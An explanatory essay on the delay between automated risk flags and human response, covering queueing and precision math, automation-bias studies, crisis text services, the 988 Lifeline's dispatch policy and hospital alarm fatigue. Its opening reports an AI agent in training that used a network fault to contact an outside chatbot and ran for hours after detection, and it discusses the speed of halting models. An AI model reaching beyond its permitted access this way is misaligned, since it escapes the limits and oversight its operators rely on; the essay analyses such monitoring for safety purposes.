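# The handoff gap between automated risk detection and human responders

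## What happens between an automated flag and a human response

Hospitals, carmakers, schools and online services use software to watch for danger. The software can rarely deal with the danger itself, so it sends a signal, and a person takes over some time later. On September 20, 2026, for example, an AI agent in training at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used a fault in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that the agent still ran for two and a half hours.

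The *handoff gap* is the interval between an automated *flag*, a signal that a person or situation may be at high risk, and the moment a human takes effective charge. The harm done in that interval depends on its length, what the system does in the meantime, and how well the people who receive the flag judge it.

### Where the time goes

A flag can pass through six stages. The first is detection, which lasts from the first sign of danger until the system raises the flag. The flag then waits in a queue until a *reviewer* is free. The reviewer checks the flag and decides whether to pass it on. If the reviewer does, a notification has to reach a *responder*, the person who acts on the situation, such as a counselor, nurse, driver, parent or police officer. The responder then has to understand what is going on, often from a short message and without having seen what led up to it, and finally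 act.

The *latency* of a stage is the time that stage takes, and the total latency is simply the sum:

total latency = detection + queue + review + notification + understanding + action

Strictly speaking, the handoff gap starts when detection ends and the system raises a flag. But the danger is present before then, so a minute lost in detection does as much harm as a minute lost later. Some systems also skip stages. A car that hands control back to its driver has no queue or reviewer, and its takeover request (the signal that the driver must resume control) serves as both flag and notification.

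The total delay is the sum of its stages, so speeding up one stage can save no more than the time that stage took. In the OpenAI incident, more than two of the two and a half hours passed after a person had started to check. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives the same figure, which excludes all the time before somebody decides to stop the job.

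The acceptable delay between a flag and a response depends on how much time is available to act. When a car can no longer steer itself, its driver may have a few seconds to take over, which is too little time for someone else to review the alert first. Police may have days or weeks to respond to a person who has written about attacking someone next month, so taking an hour to get a second opinion may be worthwhile.

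Average latency can also mislead. If help has to arrive within ten minutes, the measure that matters is the share of flags that take longer, and many flags can still take longer when the average is low. Queues are a common reason, because their length varies so much from hour to hour. Working out how long a queue gets requires knowing how many flags enter it.

### Why most flags are false alarms

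*Sensitivity* is the share of real emergencies that the system flags. The *base rate* is the share of all monitored cases that are real emergencies. *Precision*, called positive predictive value in medical research, is the share of flags that are real emergencies. When emergencies are rare, a system with 95% sensitivity can have a precision far below 95%.

A hypothetical chatbot service has 1,000,000 conversations a day, of which 100 are emergencies. Its detector flags 95% of the emergencies and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other conversations.

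- Emergencies flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- Other conversations flagged: 999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000
- All flags: about 5,095
- Precision: 95 / 5,095 ≈ 1.9%

In general, with s for sensitivity, b for the base rate and f for the share of non-emergencies that the detector wrongly flags:

precision = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

So the detector raises about 53 false flags for every real one, and it misses five emergencies a day. The ratio of false flags is this high because emergencies are rare. If 1,000 of the million conversations were emergencies instead of 100, the same detector would have a precision of 16%.

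Reducing false flags raises precision far more than improving sensitivity does. Even a detector that caught all 100 emergencies would have a precision of only 2.0%, while cutting f from 0.5% to 0.05% would raise precision to 16%. For half of the flags to be real, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one in 10,500 ordinary conversations.

Designers can usually trade one kind of error for the other by changing the score at which the detector raises a flag. Suppose a lower cutoff raises sensitivity to 99% and f to 1%. The service then catches four more emergencies a day, but its reviewers receive about 10,100 flags instead of 5,095. This could easily do more harm than good, because the additional flags may delay help for the 95 emergencies the detector was already catching.

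### How long a flag waits for a reviewer

In the example with the original detector, if a review takes five minutes on average and flags arrive at the same average rate around the clock, reviewers receive 212 flags an hour. That is about 425 hours of review work a day, enough to keep 17.7 reviewers constantly busy. Seventeen reviewers would fall further behind by about eight flags every hour. Eighteen would have just enough capacity, but a line would still form because flags arrive at irregular intervals and some reviews take much longer than others.

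Queueing theory has a standard model for this situation. Flags arrive at random moments, review times follow an exponential distribution (many short reviews and a few long ones), and c reviewers take flags from a single line in order of arrival. Let λ be the number of flags arriving per hour, here 212.3. Let μ be the number of reviews that one reviewer completes per hour, here 12. The load is a = λ/μ = 17.69. The Erlang C formula, which goes back to work on telephone exchanges, gives the probability P that a new flag has to wait at all:

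P = X / (S + X)

where X = (aᶜ / c!) × c / (c − a)

and S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)!

The average wait W, counting flags that do not wait as zero, is then:

W = P / (cμ − λ)

With 18 reviewers, P is 0.916 and the spare capacity, cμ − λ, is 216 − 212.3 = 3.7 reviews an hour, so the average wait is about 15 minutes. With 20 reviewers, P is 0.495, spare capacity is 27.7 reviews an hour, and the average wait is about one minute. Adding two reviewers, an increase of 11%, cuts the average wait by more than nine-tenths because it raises spare capacity more than sevenfold.

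Spare capacity matters even more after a surge. If flags double for one hour, about 425 arrive. Twenty reviewers complete 240 reviews in that hour, leaving a backlog of about 185. Their spare capacity is only 27.7 reviews an hour once flags return to the normal rate, so clearing the backlog takes nearly seven hours. A flag that arrives at the end of the surge waits about 46 minutes.

| Reviewers at work | Average wait in normal hours | Backlog after one hour of doubled flags | Time to clear the backlog |
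|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | grows without limit | 221 | never |
| 18 | 15 minutes | 209 | 56 hours |
| 19 | 2.6 minutes | 197 | 12.5 hours |
| 20 | 1.1 minutes | 185 | 6.7 hours |
| 22 | 17 seconds | 161 | 3.1 hours |

The last column shows a reason to go from 20 reviewers to 22 that a manager might miss by looking only at the average wait.

The example understates the staffing problem in at least two ways. It assumes a constant average rate of flags, but real flags probably come in clusters, at certain hours or after a shocking news story. It also counts only the reviewers on shift. Filling 18 seats at every hour of the week takes at least 76 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and sick leave.

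With 18 reviewers, about 52 flags are waiting at a typical moment, and on average one of them is a real emergency. One flag in seven waits longer than half an hour. An obvious remedy is to review the riskiest flags first instead of the oldest.

Reviewing urgent flags first works well, up to a point. Suppose the detector's scores put a tenth of the flags into an urgent class, and each reviewer who becomes free takes an urgent flag if there is one. The average wait for urgent flags is P / (cμ − λᵤ), where λᵤ counts only the urgent arrivals, 21 an hour. With 18 reviewers, that wait falls from 15 minutes to 17 seconds. The other nine-tenths of the flags wait a little over 16 minutes, only slightly longer than before.

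But changing the order adds no capacity. The average wait over all flags is still 15 minutes, and 17 reviewers would still fall further behind every hour. Each review still takes five minutes, and the later stages take as long as before. The method also depends entirely on the ranking. If 80 of the 95 flagged emergencies are classed as urgent, the other 15 wait longer than they would have under first come, first served. After a surge, if reviewers follow a complete ranking from most to least risky, an emergency ranked last waits until the whole backlog is gone, which takes nearly seven hours even with 20 reviewers. Changing the order also doesn't help the five emergencies that the detector missed, because they are not in the queue.

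### How people judge a flag

In an eight-hour shift, each of the 18 reviewers would look at about 94 flags and find one or two real emergencies. That ratio is likely to cause *alarm fatigue*, a slower or weaker response to alarms after many that needed no action. The opposite risk is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or lack of output, instead of checking for oneself. It can lead a person to act on a wrong flag (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it (an error of omission).

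Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the founding experiment in 1999 in "Does automation bias decision-making?" According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone.

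Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly. It failed to announce six, and on another six it gave an instruction that conflicted with the instruments.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not flag, while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six. Aviation Today (2000) reported these rates as 41% and 3%. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, or 65%. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

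Overall, the students did better with the aid. Those who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, and those without it to 83.7. The aid prevented many ordinary slips but caused a smaller number of new errors, all of them where the aid itself failed. This pattern is worrying for a system that looks for emergencies, because a missed emergency can do far more harm than many ordinary slips.

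The students followed the aid even when the gauges showed it to be wrong, although they underestimated its accuracy. They thought it was right about 82% of the time, while the true figure by Skitka's measure was 94%. Too much trust therefore does not fully explain their behavior. Alberdi et al., who studied alerting systems in health care, warn that the term "over-reliance" misdescribes such behavior and leads organizations to add training and new procedures, which address only some of its causes.

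Students with no stake in the outcome may not behave like professionals, but some professionals did no better. Aviation Today also described simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which pilots received a false message about an engine fire. Almost all of them shut down the engine, even though the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. The pilots said afterward that the message alone was not enough to act on.

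Later evidence is more mixed. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without. Five of the nine had recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real job. The high rates in the early experiments are therefore probably a poor guide to how trained reviewers behave, but they do show how common the bias can be when checking takes effort and brings little reward.

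Experts can also show automation bias in their own field, though. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave written cases of acute respiratory failure to 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination, and each condition required a different treatment. Each clinician treated three patients alone and then six with an AI model's help. A randomly chosen group saw all the model's predictions, including the wrong ones. For the rest, the model withheld the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician.

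The main analysis covers only the conditions for which the model's prediction was wrong or withheld:

| | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Prediction withheld, model defers | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions led clinicians to give more unneeded treatments and miss more needed ones. Withholding those predictions returned unneeded treatments to their previous level, but clinicians continued to miss needed ones. "The model defers to you" explicitly hands the judgment to a human, yet clinicians did not then judge as they would have without the model. They may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though each had ticked a box confirming that it was not such a sign.

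The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could have played some part, but it alone would not explain why only one of the two kinds of error returned to its old level. Experience with decision-support software may protect clinicians. When the model deferred, missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points among those who had used such software before and by 13 points among the others. Jabbour and colleagues treat that comparison as exploratory.

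Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had a more encouraging result in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. They asked 66 law students to check debt cases that a creditor stood to win because the defendant had not responded. For a random half of the students, an AI assistant flagged legal requirements that a case seemed to fail and linked each recommendation to the supporting passage in the file. These students were 6.0% more accurate than the others and 25.9% faster on the average requirement, and they rejected fewer sound cases. When they rejected a case over the amount of the debt, they were right 57% of the time, compared with 30% for students working alone. They accepted some of the assistant's mistakes but caught most.

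The most likely reason for the difference is that the law students could check a recommendation in seconds by reading the quoted passage, while the clinicians had only a score from 0 to 100 for each condition. This is a good reason to send reviewers the evidence with the flag. Doing so would also reduce delay. In the invented chatbot service, saving 26% of the time per review would cut the workload from 17.7 reviewers to 13.1. It is less certain that the gain would carry over to conversations, because a date in a debt file can be checked against the complaint, but one quoted line from a distressed person may not show whether they mean it.

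### What the system can do in the meantime

*Interim behavior* is what the system does between raising a flag and a human taking over. The simplest option is to carry on as before. This has no downside when the flag is false, and it may be right when a human will respond within moments. But when the flag is real and the wait is long, the danger remains, or grows if the system's normal operation is contributing to it.

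The system can instead restrict what it does. For instance, a chatbot can stop answering questions about weapons or medication doses, and a social network can hold back a post. This limits how much the system adds to the danger, but the person may then go somewhere that nobody monitors.

A third possibility is for the system to hold the person's attention until a human arrives. Crisis workers do something similar in a warm handoff, in which the first party stays in contact until the next one has taken over. Holding the person's attention makes sense only if a responder is coming.

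Some systems can move to a safer state. Engineers of automated vehicles call this a minimal risk maneuver, and it usually means stopping. On an ordinary street, stopping is generally safer, though it brings risks of its own. A conversation with a suicidal person has no obvious safer state, since ending the conversation may leave that person alone.

Finally, the system can sound an alarm, lock a door or alert the police without a human check. This removes the queue and the review, but it also sends every mistaken flag straight to the responder.

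Precision sets a limit on how drastic any of these measures can be. Suppose a measure prevents an amount of harm B when the emergency is real and causes an amount of harm C when the flag is false. With p for precision, it does more good than harm only if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

In the chatbot example there are 53 false flags for every real one, so B has to be more than 53 times C. Showing the person a crisis line number very likely passes that test, because C is close to zero. Sending police might well fail it, because they would go to about 5,000 homes where nothing is wrong to reach 95 where something is.

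The length of the gap affects B. If a human takes over within a minute, an interim measure can prevent little harm, but if the wait is several hours, it may prevent a great deal. A service with slow reviewers therefore has more reason to act in the meantime, but slow review doesn't make its flags more accurate. The service can reserve stronger measures for the flags with the highest scores. If 80 of the 95 flagged emergencies are in the urgent tenth, as supposed above, that class contains about five false flags for every real one, and a measure that failed the test at 53 to one may pass at five to one.

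## Crisis text services that put the riskiest messages first

Crisis Text Line, a US nonprofit whose volunteers counsel people by text message, has ranked waiting texters by risk since it opened in 2013. Its *Annual Trends* reports that people contacted it more than 1.5 million times in 2025. A flag from the software changes only the order in which volunteers answer. Texters the software misses still reach a volunteer if they keep waiting, and the volunteer asks every texter about suicide. A missed emergency therefore means a longer wait, which is less harmful than a miss in a system where nobody looks at unflagged cases.

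### How the ranking works

Crisis Text Line first prioritized texters using a list of 50 words that staff had picked mostly by instinct. If one of them appeared in a texter's opening messages, the conversation turned orange on the volunteers' screens and went to the top of the queue. The organization's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* reports that the list flagged people who wrote that they were depressed but not suicidal, because the message contained the word "suicidal". It also missed people who described what they were about to do without using any of the 50 words.

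The replacement learned from the volunteers' own judgments. After a conversation, the volunteer fills in a survey that records how high the texter's risk turned out to be. The developers took the first few messages of texters whom volunteers had rated high-risk and looked for words and phrases that were unusually common in them. Their measure was pointwise mutual information:

PMI(w, h) = log [ P(w, h) / (P(w) × P(h)) ]

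Here w means that a phrase appears in the opening messages, and h means that the volunteer later rates the texter high-risk. The score is above zero when the two occur together more often than they would by chance. On more than 45,000 new conversations, this model raised 52% fewer false alarms than the word list and lowered the miss rate by 13%. Most of the gain thus came from putting fewer texters who were not high-risk at the top of the queue.

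A later version combined several neural networks trained on the same kind of survey answers. It also used only the opening messages, and it identified 86% of the people at severe imminent risk, according to Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis*. The volunteer's rating draws on the whole conversation, so the model learns to predict from the opening messages what a volunteer will find out half an hour later.

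The ratings have weaknesses as training data, though. Volunteers can rate only the texters who waited long enough to talk, so the data leaves out those who gave up. With the word list, volunteers could also see that a conversation was orange before they rated it, which may have influenced some ratings.

Other signals can be a better guide to risk than obvious words. *Text Psychometrics* (Low, Mair and colleagues, 2026) tested 49 known suicide risk factors on crisis counseling conversations. Mentions of lethal means, the police, depressed mood and anxiety distinguished the conversations that ended with a call to emergency services. Texters in those conversations also wrote more than their counselors did, which no keyword list could detect.

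The time this ranking saves is harder to establish. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, report that a machine learning model cut Crisis Text Line's median wait for high-risk texters from 8 minutes to 3. The wait that a quarter of these texters exceeded (the 75th percentile) fell from 35 minutes to 11. Moving people up a queue would be expected to shorten the longest waits most.

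But Swaminathan and colleagues were repeating a result from Crisis Text Line, and they do not say when or how the service measured it. The numbers also don't fit the service's claim that it could answer 94% of high-risk texters in under five minutes. If a quarter of them waited more than 11 minutes, at most 75% can have had an answer within five. The figures probably come from different years or use different definitions of high risk. More volunteers would also have shortened the waits, even without a model.

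Ranking should matter most during surges, and the reported results for those periods are good. Around election night in 2016, text volume was four times normal for 48 hours, and high-risk texters still waited only 39 seconds on average, though that figure doesn't cover the wait for other texters.

### The wait and the assessment

Texters get an automatic greeting before a volunteer joins. The version in Crisis Text Line's *Everybody Hurts* (2020) told them that they were not alone and linked to the terms of service. A second message offered "Resources and coping skills while we connect you", with another link, and asked what the crisis was. The model ranks the reply to this question, so a person who answers "hi" gives it very little information to use.

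The example greeting in Crisis Text Line's *Texting FAQs* thanks the person, explains that they will text with a volunteer and asks what is on their mind, but it has no link to coping skills. It also includes the phrase "we're 100% real!", and the page labels these automatic lines as the counselor's. A texter could easily believe that a person wrote them and that the wait was over. Sending the greeting during the wait takes little effort and is nearly harmless, so it passes any test of benefits against drawbacks, but it does little for someone in immediate danger. The service relies on keeping the wait short, usually within five minutes.

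Once connected, the volunteer asks whether the texter has thoughts of suicide, then whether they have a plan, access to the means, and a time frame of a day or two. A texter who answers yes to all four is at imminent risk. The volunteer then tries to agree on a safety plan with them, which may involve putting the means in another room or contacting someone they trust. If that fails, a supervisor from the clinical staff, who can follow the conversation live, decides whether to call 911. Crisis Text Line (2020) reported that 0.82% of conversations, or about 28 a day, ended with a 911 call.

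The dispatch rate is much higher when a texter is at imminent risk. From the service's launch to the end of 2019, volunteers resolved 51,100 such conversations by getting the texter to agree to a safety plan, and the service sent emergency responders in another 30,500, or 37% of the total. *Everybody Hurts* also gives a lower figure of 26,300 calls to 911, which would make the rate 34%.

The volunteer keeps texting while the supervisor deals with 911. This warm handoff takes two people, since one person could hardly brief a dispatcher and text with a suicidal person at the same time. It also keeps the texter in conversation through what may be the longest part of the gap, the search for their location. On December 1, 2017, a viral Instagram post brought record numbers of texters, and one of them described in the opening message an attempt already under way. The model moved the message to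 the top, and a volunteer replied within 20 seconds. Ranking had made the first reply very fast, but emergency services still had to find the texter, starting from little more than a phone number, and did so within an hour.

### CMD-1, where the software took most of the time

Patients also report emergencies through channels meant for routine messages. Cerebral, an online mental health company with more than 200,000 patients, lets them message their care team about appointments and prescriptions, but some write about suicide. In 2022 the company deployed Crisis Message Detector 1 (CMD-1), which Swaminathan and colleagues built to find messages about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and threats to kill others. Its methods are simple by current standards, but few systems have such a complete public account of their delays.

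A message first had to contain at least one of 275 words and phrases common in crisis messages. If it did, a logistic regression estimated the probability p that it was a crisis:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

Each x measures how prominent one phrase of up to five words is in the message, with more weight for phrases that are rare elsewhere. Each b is a weight learned from labeled examples. If p was above 0.01, the software posted the message, the time it was sent, and a link to the patient's record in a chat channel for crisis specialists. A specialist read the message and pressed a button to mark the flag as appropriate or inappropriate.

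The threshold is low because the developers treated a miss as much worse than a false alarm. They asked six clinicians, managers and data scientists how many false alarms they would review to avoid one miss, and the group settled on 20. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and p is the probability that a message signals a crisis, posting the message is worthwhile when 20 × p > 1 − p, or when p is above 1/21 (0.048). This assumes the model's probabilities are accurate. CMD-1's were not entirely accurate, and the cutoff that gave the lowest weighted total of misses and false alarms in practice was 0.01. Swaminathan argued in Stanford HAI's *Using NLP to Detect Mental Health Crises* (2024) that the clinical teams who will use the model, not its builders, should choose such a cutoff.

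In October 2022, patients sent 102,471 messages, of which 0.55% were true crises. CMD-1 had a sensitivity of 0.98 and a precision of 0.66. That precision is unusually high for such a rare event, largely because the word filter removed about 90% of messages, which raised the share of crises among the rest to 5.4%. The regression then wrongly flagged 3% of the remaining harmless messages. If it had wrongly flagged 3% of all harmless messages, precision would have been about 15%. Specialists received roughly 27 posts a day, about nine of which were false alarms.

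The reported sensitivity may be somewhat too high. Staff read the messages that CMD-1 did not flag during their usual work, but no specialist labeled each one for the test. A miss counted only if staff recognized the crisis and forwarded the message, as company policy required, and a specialist then recorded it. The developers assumed that every other unflagged message was harmless. The October test was also easier in one respect than an earlier test on 481 messages, many written by patients in the week before a crisis. In the earlier test, CMD-1 wrongly flagged 88% of the messages that were not crises. It could distinguish suicidal messages from questions about appointments, but had much more trouble distinguishing them from other messages by people in serious distress.

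Specialists triaged flagged messages within minutes:

| Stage | Median time, range across days |
|---|---|
| From the patient's message to CMD-1's post | 8 to 11 minutes |
| From the post to a specialist's decision | 0 to 1 minute |
| From the patient's message to a specialist's decision | 8 to 13 minutes |

Nearly all of the delay came before the message reached the specialists. The software ran once every ten minutes, so a message waited five minutes on average for the next run. The remaining three to six minutes were presumably spent moving and processing data. Running the software every minute would have saved about four and a half minutes per message, while an instant response from the specialists would have saved only one minute.

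Swaminathan and colleagues compare these times with an earlier figure of more than nine hours. The improvement was probably large, but the comparison is rough. The earlier figure, from an internal analysis, is an average, which a few very slow replies can raise, while the new figure is a median. The earlier figure also measures response times for chat messages in general, while the new one measures how fast specialists judged messages that CMD-1 had flagged. There was no control group, so other changes at the company could have contributed.

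More importantly, the measured time ended when a specialist pressed a button. Stanford HAI's article describes the result as a shorter time "to reach a patient in crisis", but nobody had necessarily reached the patient by then. The difference can be large, as Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) found in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, a study of a mental health chatbot called Sona. Alerts came from a questionnaire or from a language model that read each conversation after it ended. Clinicians began trying to contact the person an average of 11.5 minutes after an alert. They eventually reached only 73 of the 172 people, or 42%.

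In an earlier phase of the same study, clinicians relied mainly on phone calls and reached 31%. Adding text messages may have helped, although the second group of participants also differed from the first. Attempts to contact more than half of the people flagged never led to a conversation, so for them the 11.5-minute response time measures only how quickly clinicians tried to reach them. The language model read each chat only after it ended, so the 11.5 minutes also exclude the time between a disclosure and the end of the chat.

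### Moderators who are already in the conversation

One way to avoid losing people in the handoff is to have a human in the conversation before the software flags a risk. Supportiv, a US company, runs anonymous group chats where up to five people with similar problems talk with each other and a trained moderator. A language model reads the messages and alerts the moderator to signs of suicidal thinking. In *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support*, Shukla, Balaji and colleagues (2026) analyzed 169,181 of these chats from 2024. All of the researchers are current or former Supportiv employees.

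After a flag, the moderator asks the user directly whether they want to kill themselves right now. If the answer is unclear, a second question asks whether they can commit to staying safe for 24 hours. Users who say yes to the first or no to the second get a referral to crisis services. In those cases, moderators asked the first question an average of 71 seconds after the model's flag. They needed that time to read the context and type, but didn't have to open a case or call anyone.

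The model had a sensitivity of 87.5% and a precision of 46%. Shukla and colleagues calculated both by treating the moderators' decisions as correct, although moderators could see the model's flags when deciding. If automation bias led a moderator to follow a mistaken flag, that flag would count as correct. A second language model checked the classifications and seldom disagreed with the moderators, which is some reassurance. Moderators also raised 1,799 alarms that the model did not, so they were clearly not relying only on its flags.

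The slowest measured step was from the last assessment question to the referral, which took moderators an average of 245 seconds. Shukla and colleagues explain that moderators and other users usually kept talking to the person during this time. Moderators used it to confirm the risk, calm the situation and show that they took the person's feelings seriously. Some users were also slow to answer. The standard deviation was 557 seconds, more than twice the mean, so a typical referral was probably faster than 245 seconds and a few took much longer.

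Eliminating those four minutes would reduce latency, but it could be a mistake. The referral takes the user out of the group and opens a page with links to crisis lines and 911. Supportiv doesn't know who its users are, so it can't call them back, send help, or tell whether they contacted anyone. The conversation before the referral is the last human contact the service can be sure of. However, nobody has shown that those minutes made people more likely to use the links. The study found that users' messages became less despairing during a chat, but it excluded users with active suicidal intent from that analysis.

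### The 988 Lifeline's rules and its speed

The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline is the national US service for calls, texts and chats. The nonprofit Vibrant Emotional Health administers it for SAMHSA, the federal agency for mental health and substance abuse. Like Crisis Text Line, it sends emergency services to some people without their consent. Under 988 Lifeline's *Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), counselors must begin with the least invasive option, ideally a plan that the person helps to make. They may involve emergency services without consent only as a last resort, when a suicide attempt is already in progress or when a person at imminent risk will not or cannot act to stay safe even after counselors have tried less invasive options.

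In those situations, the policy requires the counselor to request a dispatch "with or without" the person's consent. 988 Lifeline's *Suicide Safety Policy 2024 Supplemental Guide* (2026) adds that counselors should document how they tried to win the person's cooperation before any involuntary step. They are also expected to stay in contact until help arrives, if the person lets them. Staying in contact is especially important because 988 counselors cannot see a caller's exact location, as CBS News reported. A caller who stays on the line may still give an address or agree to a plan that makes the dispatch unnecessary.

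The policy can only help people who get through. In 2020, the Lifeline's predecessor answered about 30% of chats and 56% of texts, according to figures cited by Swaminathan and colleagues. The 988 number opened in July 2022, and by September 2025 the network had received about 19.1 million calls, texts and chats. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that over that period monthly calls rose by about 87%, chats by 23% and texts by 260%. The share of calls answered rose, while the shares of texts and chats answered fluctuated. SAMHSA set local centers a goal of answering more than 90% of texts and chats by September 2026.

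Local centers in Alabama answered 68% of the state's contacts in July 2022 and 93% in June 2026, according to the Alabama Department of Mental Health's *988* (2026). The average time to answer was under a minute in both months. A contact that no local center answers within a set time goes to a national backup center, according to SAMHSA's *988 Lifeline Performance Metrics*, so not everyone in the other 7% gave up. The official answer time starts only after the person chooses a service from the opening menu, so their full wait is somewhat longer.

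A model can't rank phone calls by what callers say before someone answers, because they haven't said anything yet. Keeping waits short for calls therefore requires enough staff and good routing.

### Sending police without consent

Sending emergency services without a person's consent is the most disputed part of this system, because in many places police officers respond. *The Problem With 988* (2024), a report by the peer-support hotline Trans Lifeline, calls for an end to all non-consensual interventions. It draws mainly on the experiences of people who have sought help. An unwanted police visit can frighten or injure a person in crisis, or end in forced hospitalization. It may also make the person unwilling to ever be honest with a counselor again.

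The possibility of a visit can do harm even when none takes place. CBS News cited a Pew survey in which about one in five adults worried that using 988 would bring law enforcement or a forced hospital stay. Some of them will presumably not call. Answer rates and dispatch statistics don't count people who never call, so the service could be losing people in danger without knowing it.

988 Lifeline (2024) replies that its primary mission is to prevent suicide, and that it expects counselors to call the police or 911 only if harm is imminent or under way and if no less invasive plan is possible. Christopher Drapeau, Vibrant's director of research and evaluation, told CBS News that involuntary intervention is "the last resort." Critics doubt that this restraint is new. An earlier revision of the policy dropped the term "active rescue," which referred to sending help without consent. Jess Stohlmann-Rainey,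 a former crisis line director, told Mad in America that "in a functional way, it is not that different."

The research is inconclusive. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, rates much of the evidence as weak. One study it covers looked at 646 calls to the Veterans Crisis Line from a single week in 2010 and found that 84% had a favorable outcome. The study counted an outcome as favorable if the responder resolved the problem during the call or referred the caller to a local provider, so the 84% figure doesn't measure whether callers were safe a month later.

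There is even less research on text services. A 2026 scoping review, *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, found seven studies of text-based crisis intervention, all from Canada, the United States or the Netherlands. The research lacks a comparison of similar people at imminent risk who did and did not receive an involuntary dispatch. Randomly assigning people to those groups would be very hard to justify ethically.

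Without that comparison, the two situations in the 988 policy deserve separate judgments. When an attempt is in progress, the case for sending an ambulance without consent is strong, because the counselor is almost certainly right about the danger and an ambulance may be the only way to prevent a death. If a person has a plan and refuses to cooperate, the counselor has to predict the danger. Some of these people would have survived without a dispatch, and for them the visit does only harm. Nobody knows how many, because the records don't show whether a dispatch saved the person who survived.

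Sending different responders could reduce the harm in both situations. According to the policy summary in 988 Lifeline's *Research and Evaluation*, the Lifeline asks centers to prefer alternatives to 911 and to set up formal partnerships with mobile crisis teams. Some 988 and 911 staff also visit each other's workplaces. An interview published by Policy Research Associates, a consulting firm, describes the aim as moving from a "handoff of risk" to "shared responsibility". A mobile team is less threatening than a patrol car, but it helps in an emergency only if it is on duty nearby and can arrive about as fast.

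## Hospital alarms and the staff who answer them

Hospital staff who answer a flag are usually on the same floor as the patient. Unlike crisis services, they don't have to trace a phone number, so the delay depends mostly on how many flags they receive and how many they believe.

Hospitals use two kinds of warning system, which give staff very different amounts of time to respond. A bedside monitor sounds an alarm when a patient's heart rhythm, breathing or oxygen level crosses a limit, and a nurse may have only minutes to act. A prediction system uses the electronic health record to estimate which patients will get worse over the next several hours, which leaves time for a second opinion.

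### How many alarms a monitor raises

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, for 31 days. The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. Each occupied bed averaged 187 audible alarms a day, or one about every eight minutes, even though the hospital had silenced the types it considered unimportant.

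Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six heart rhythm problems against the stored recordings and found that 88.8% were false. The false alarm rate was 67% for asystole, in which the heart stops beating, and 95% for accelerated ventricular rhythm, which needs no treatment even when it is real.

Many of the true alarms didn't call for action either. The monitors raised 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal, and 502 of them were correct. One patient accounted for 334 of the correct alarms, and an implanted device ended each of those episodes automatically. Of the other 168, only 12 lasted 30 seconds or longer, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. Those 12 came from six patients, five of whom died. Nurses had to find these alarms among thousands that sounded the same.

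A few patients caused many of the alarms. One patient produced 45% of the alarms that the nurse scientists checked, because the heart's electrical signal was weak in six of the seven available recordings, though clear in the seventh, and the software undercounted the beats. Another patient, who had a long-standing irregular heartbeat, set off 211 alarms an hour for six days because nobody had adjusted the default limits for that patient. Ordinary activities such as brushing teeth could also look like a lethal heart rhythm.

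### Whether ignoring alarms is reasonable

Alarm fatigue became a national concern in the United States after the press reported a patient's death in 2010. The monitor had sounded several low heart rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

For a long time the evidence was mostly anecdotal. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) covered 24 observational studies of monitor alarms. The share of alarms that were actionable, meaning that they warranted attention or treatment, ranged from less than 1% to 36% across these studies. Only two of them tested whether nurses who heard more alarms responded more slowly.

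A 2015 video study by Christopher Bonafide, a pediatrician at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, and colleagues found that nurses responded more slowly to an alarm the more non-actionable alarms they had been exposed to in the previous two hours. This was true in both the intensive care unit and an ordinary ward. Another study, on an adult ward, found that nurses took 58 seconds to reach patients with the most alarms and 45 seconds to reach those with the fewest. But it found no link between response time and false alarms, so the nurses may have been slower simply because they were busier.

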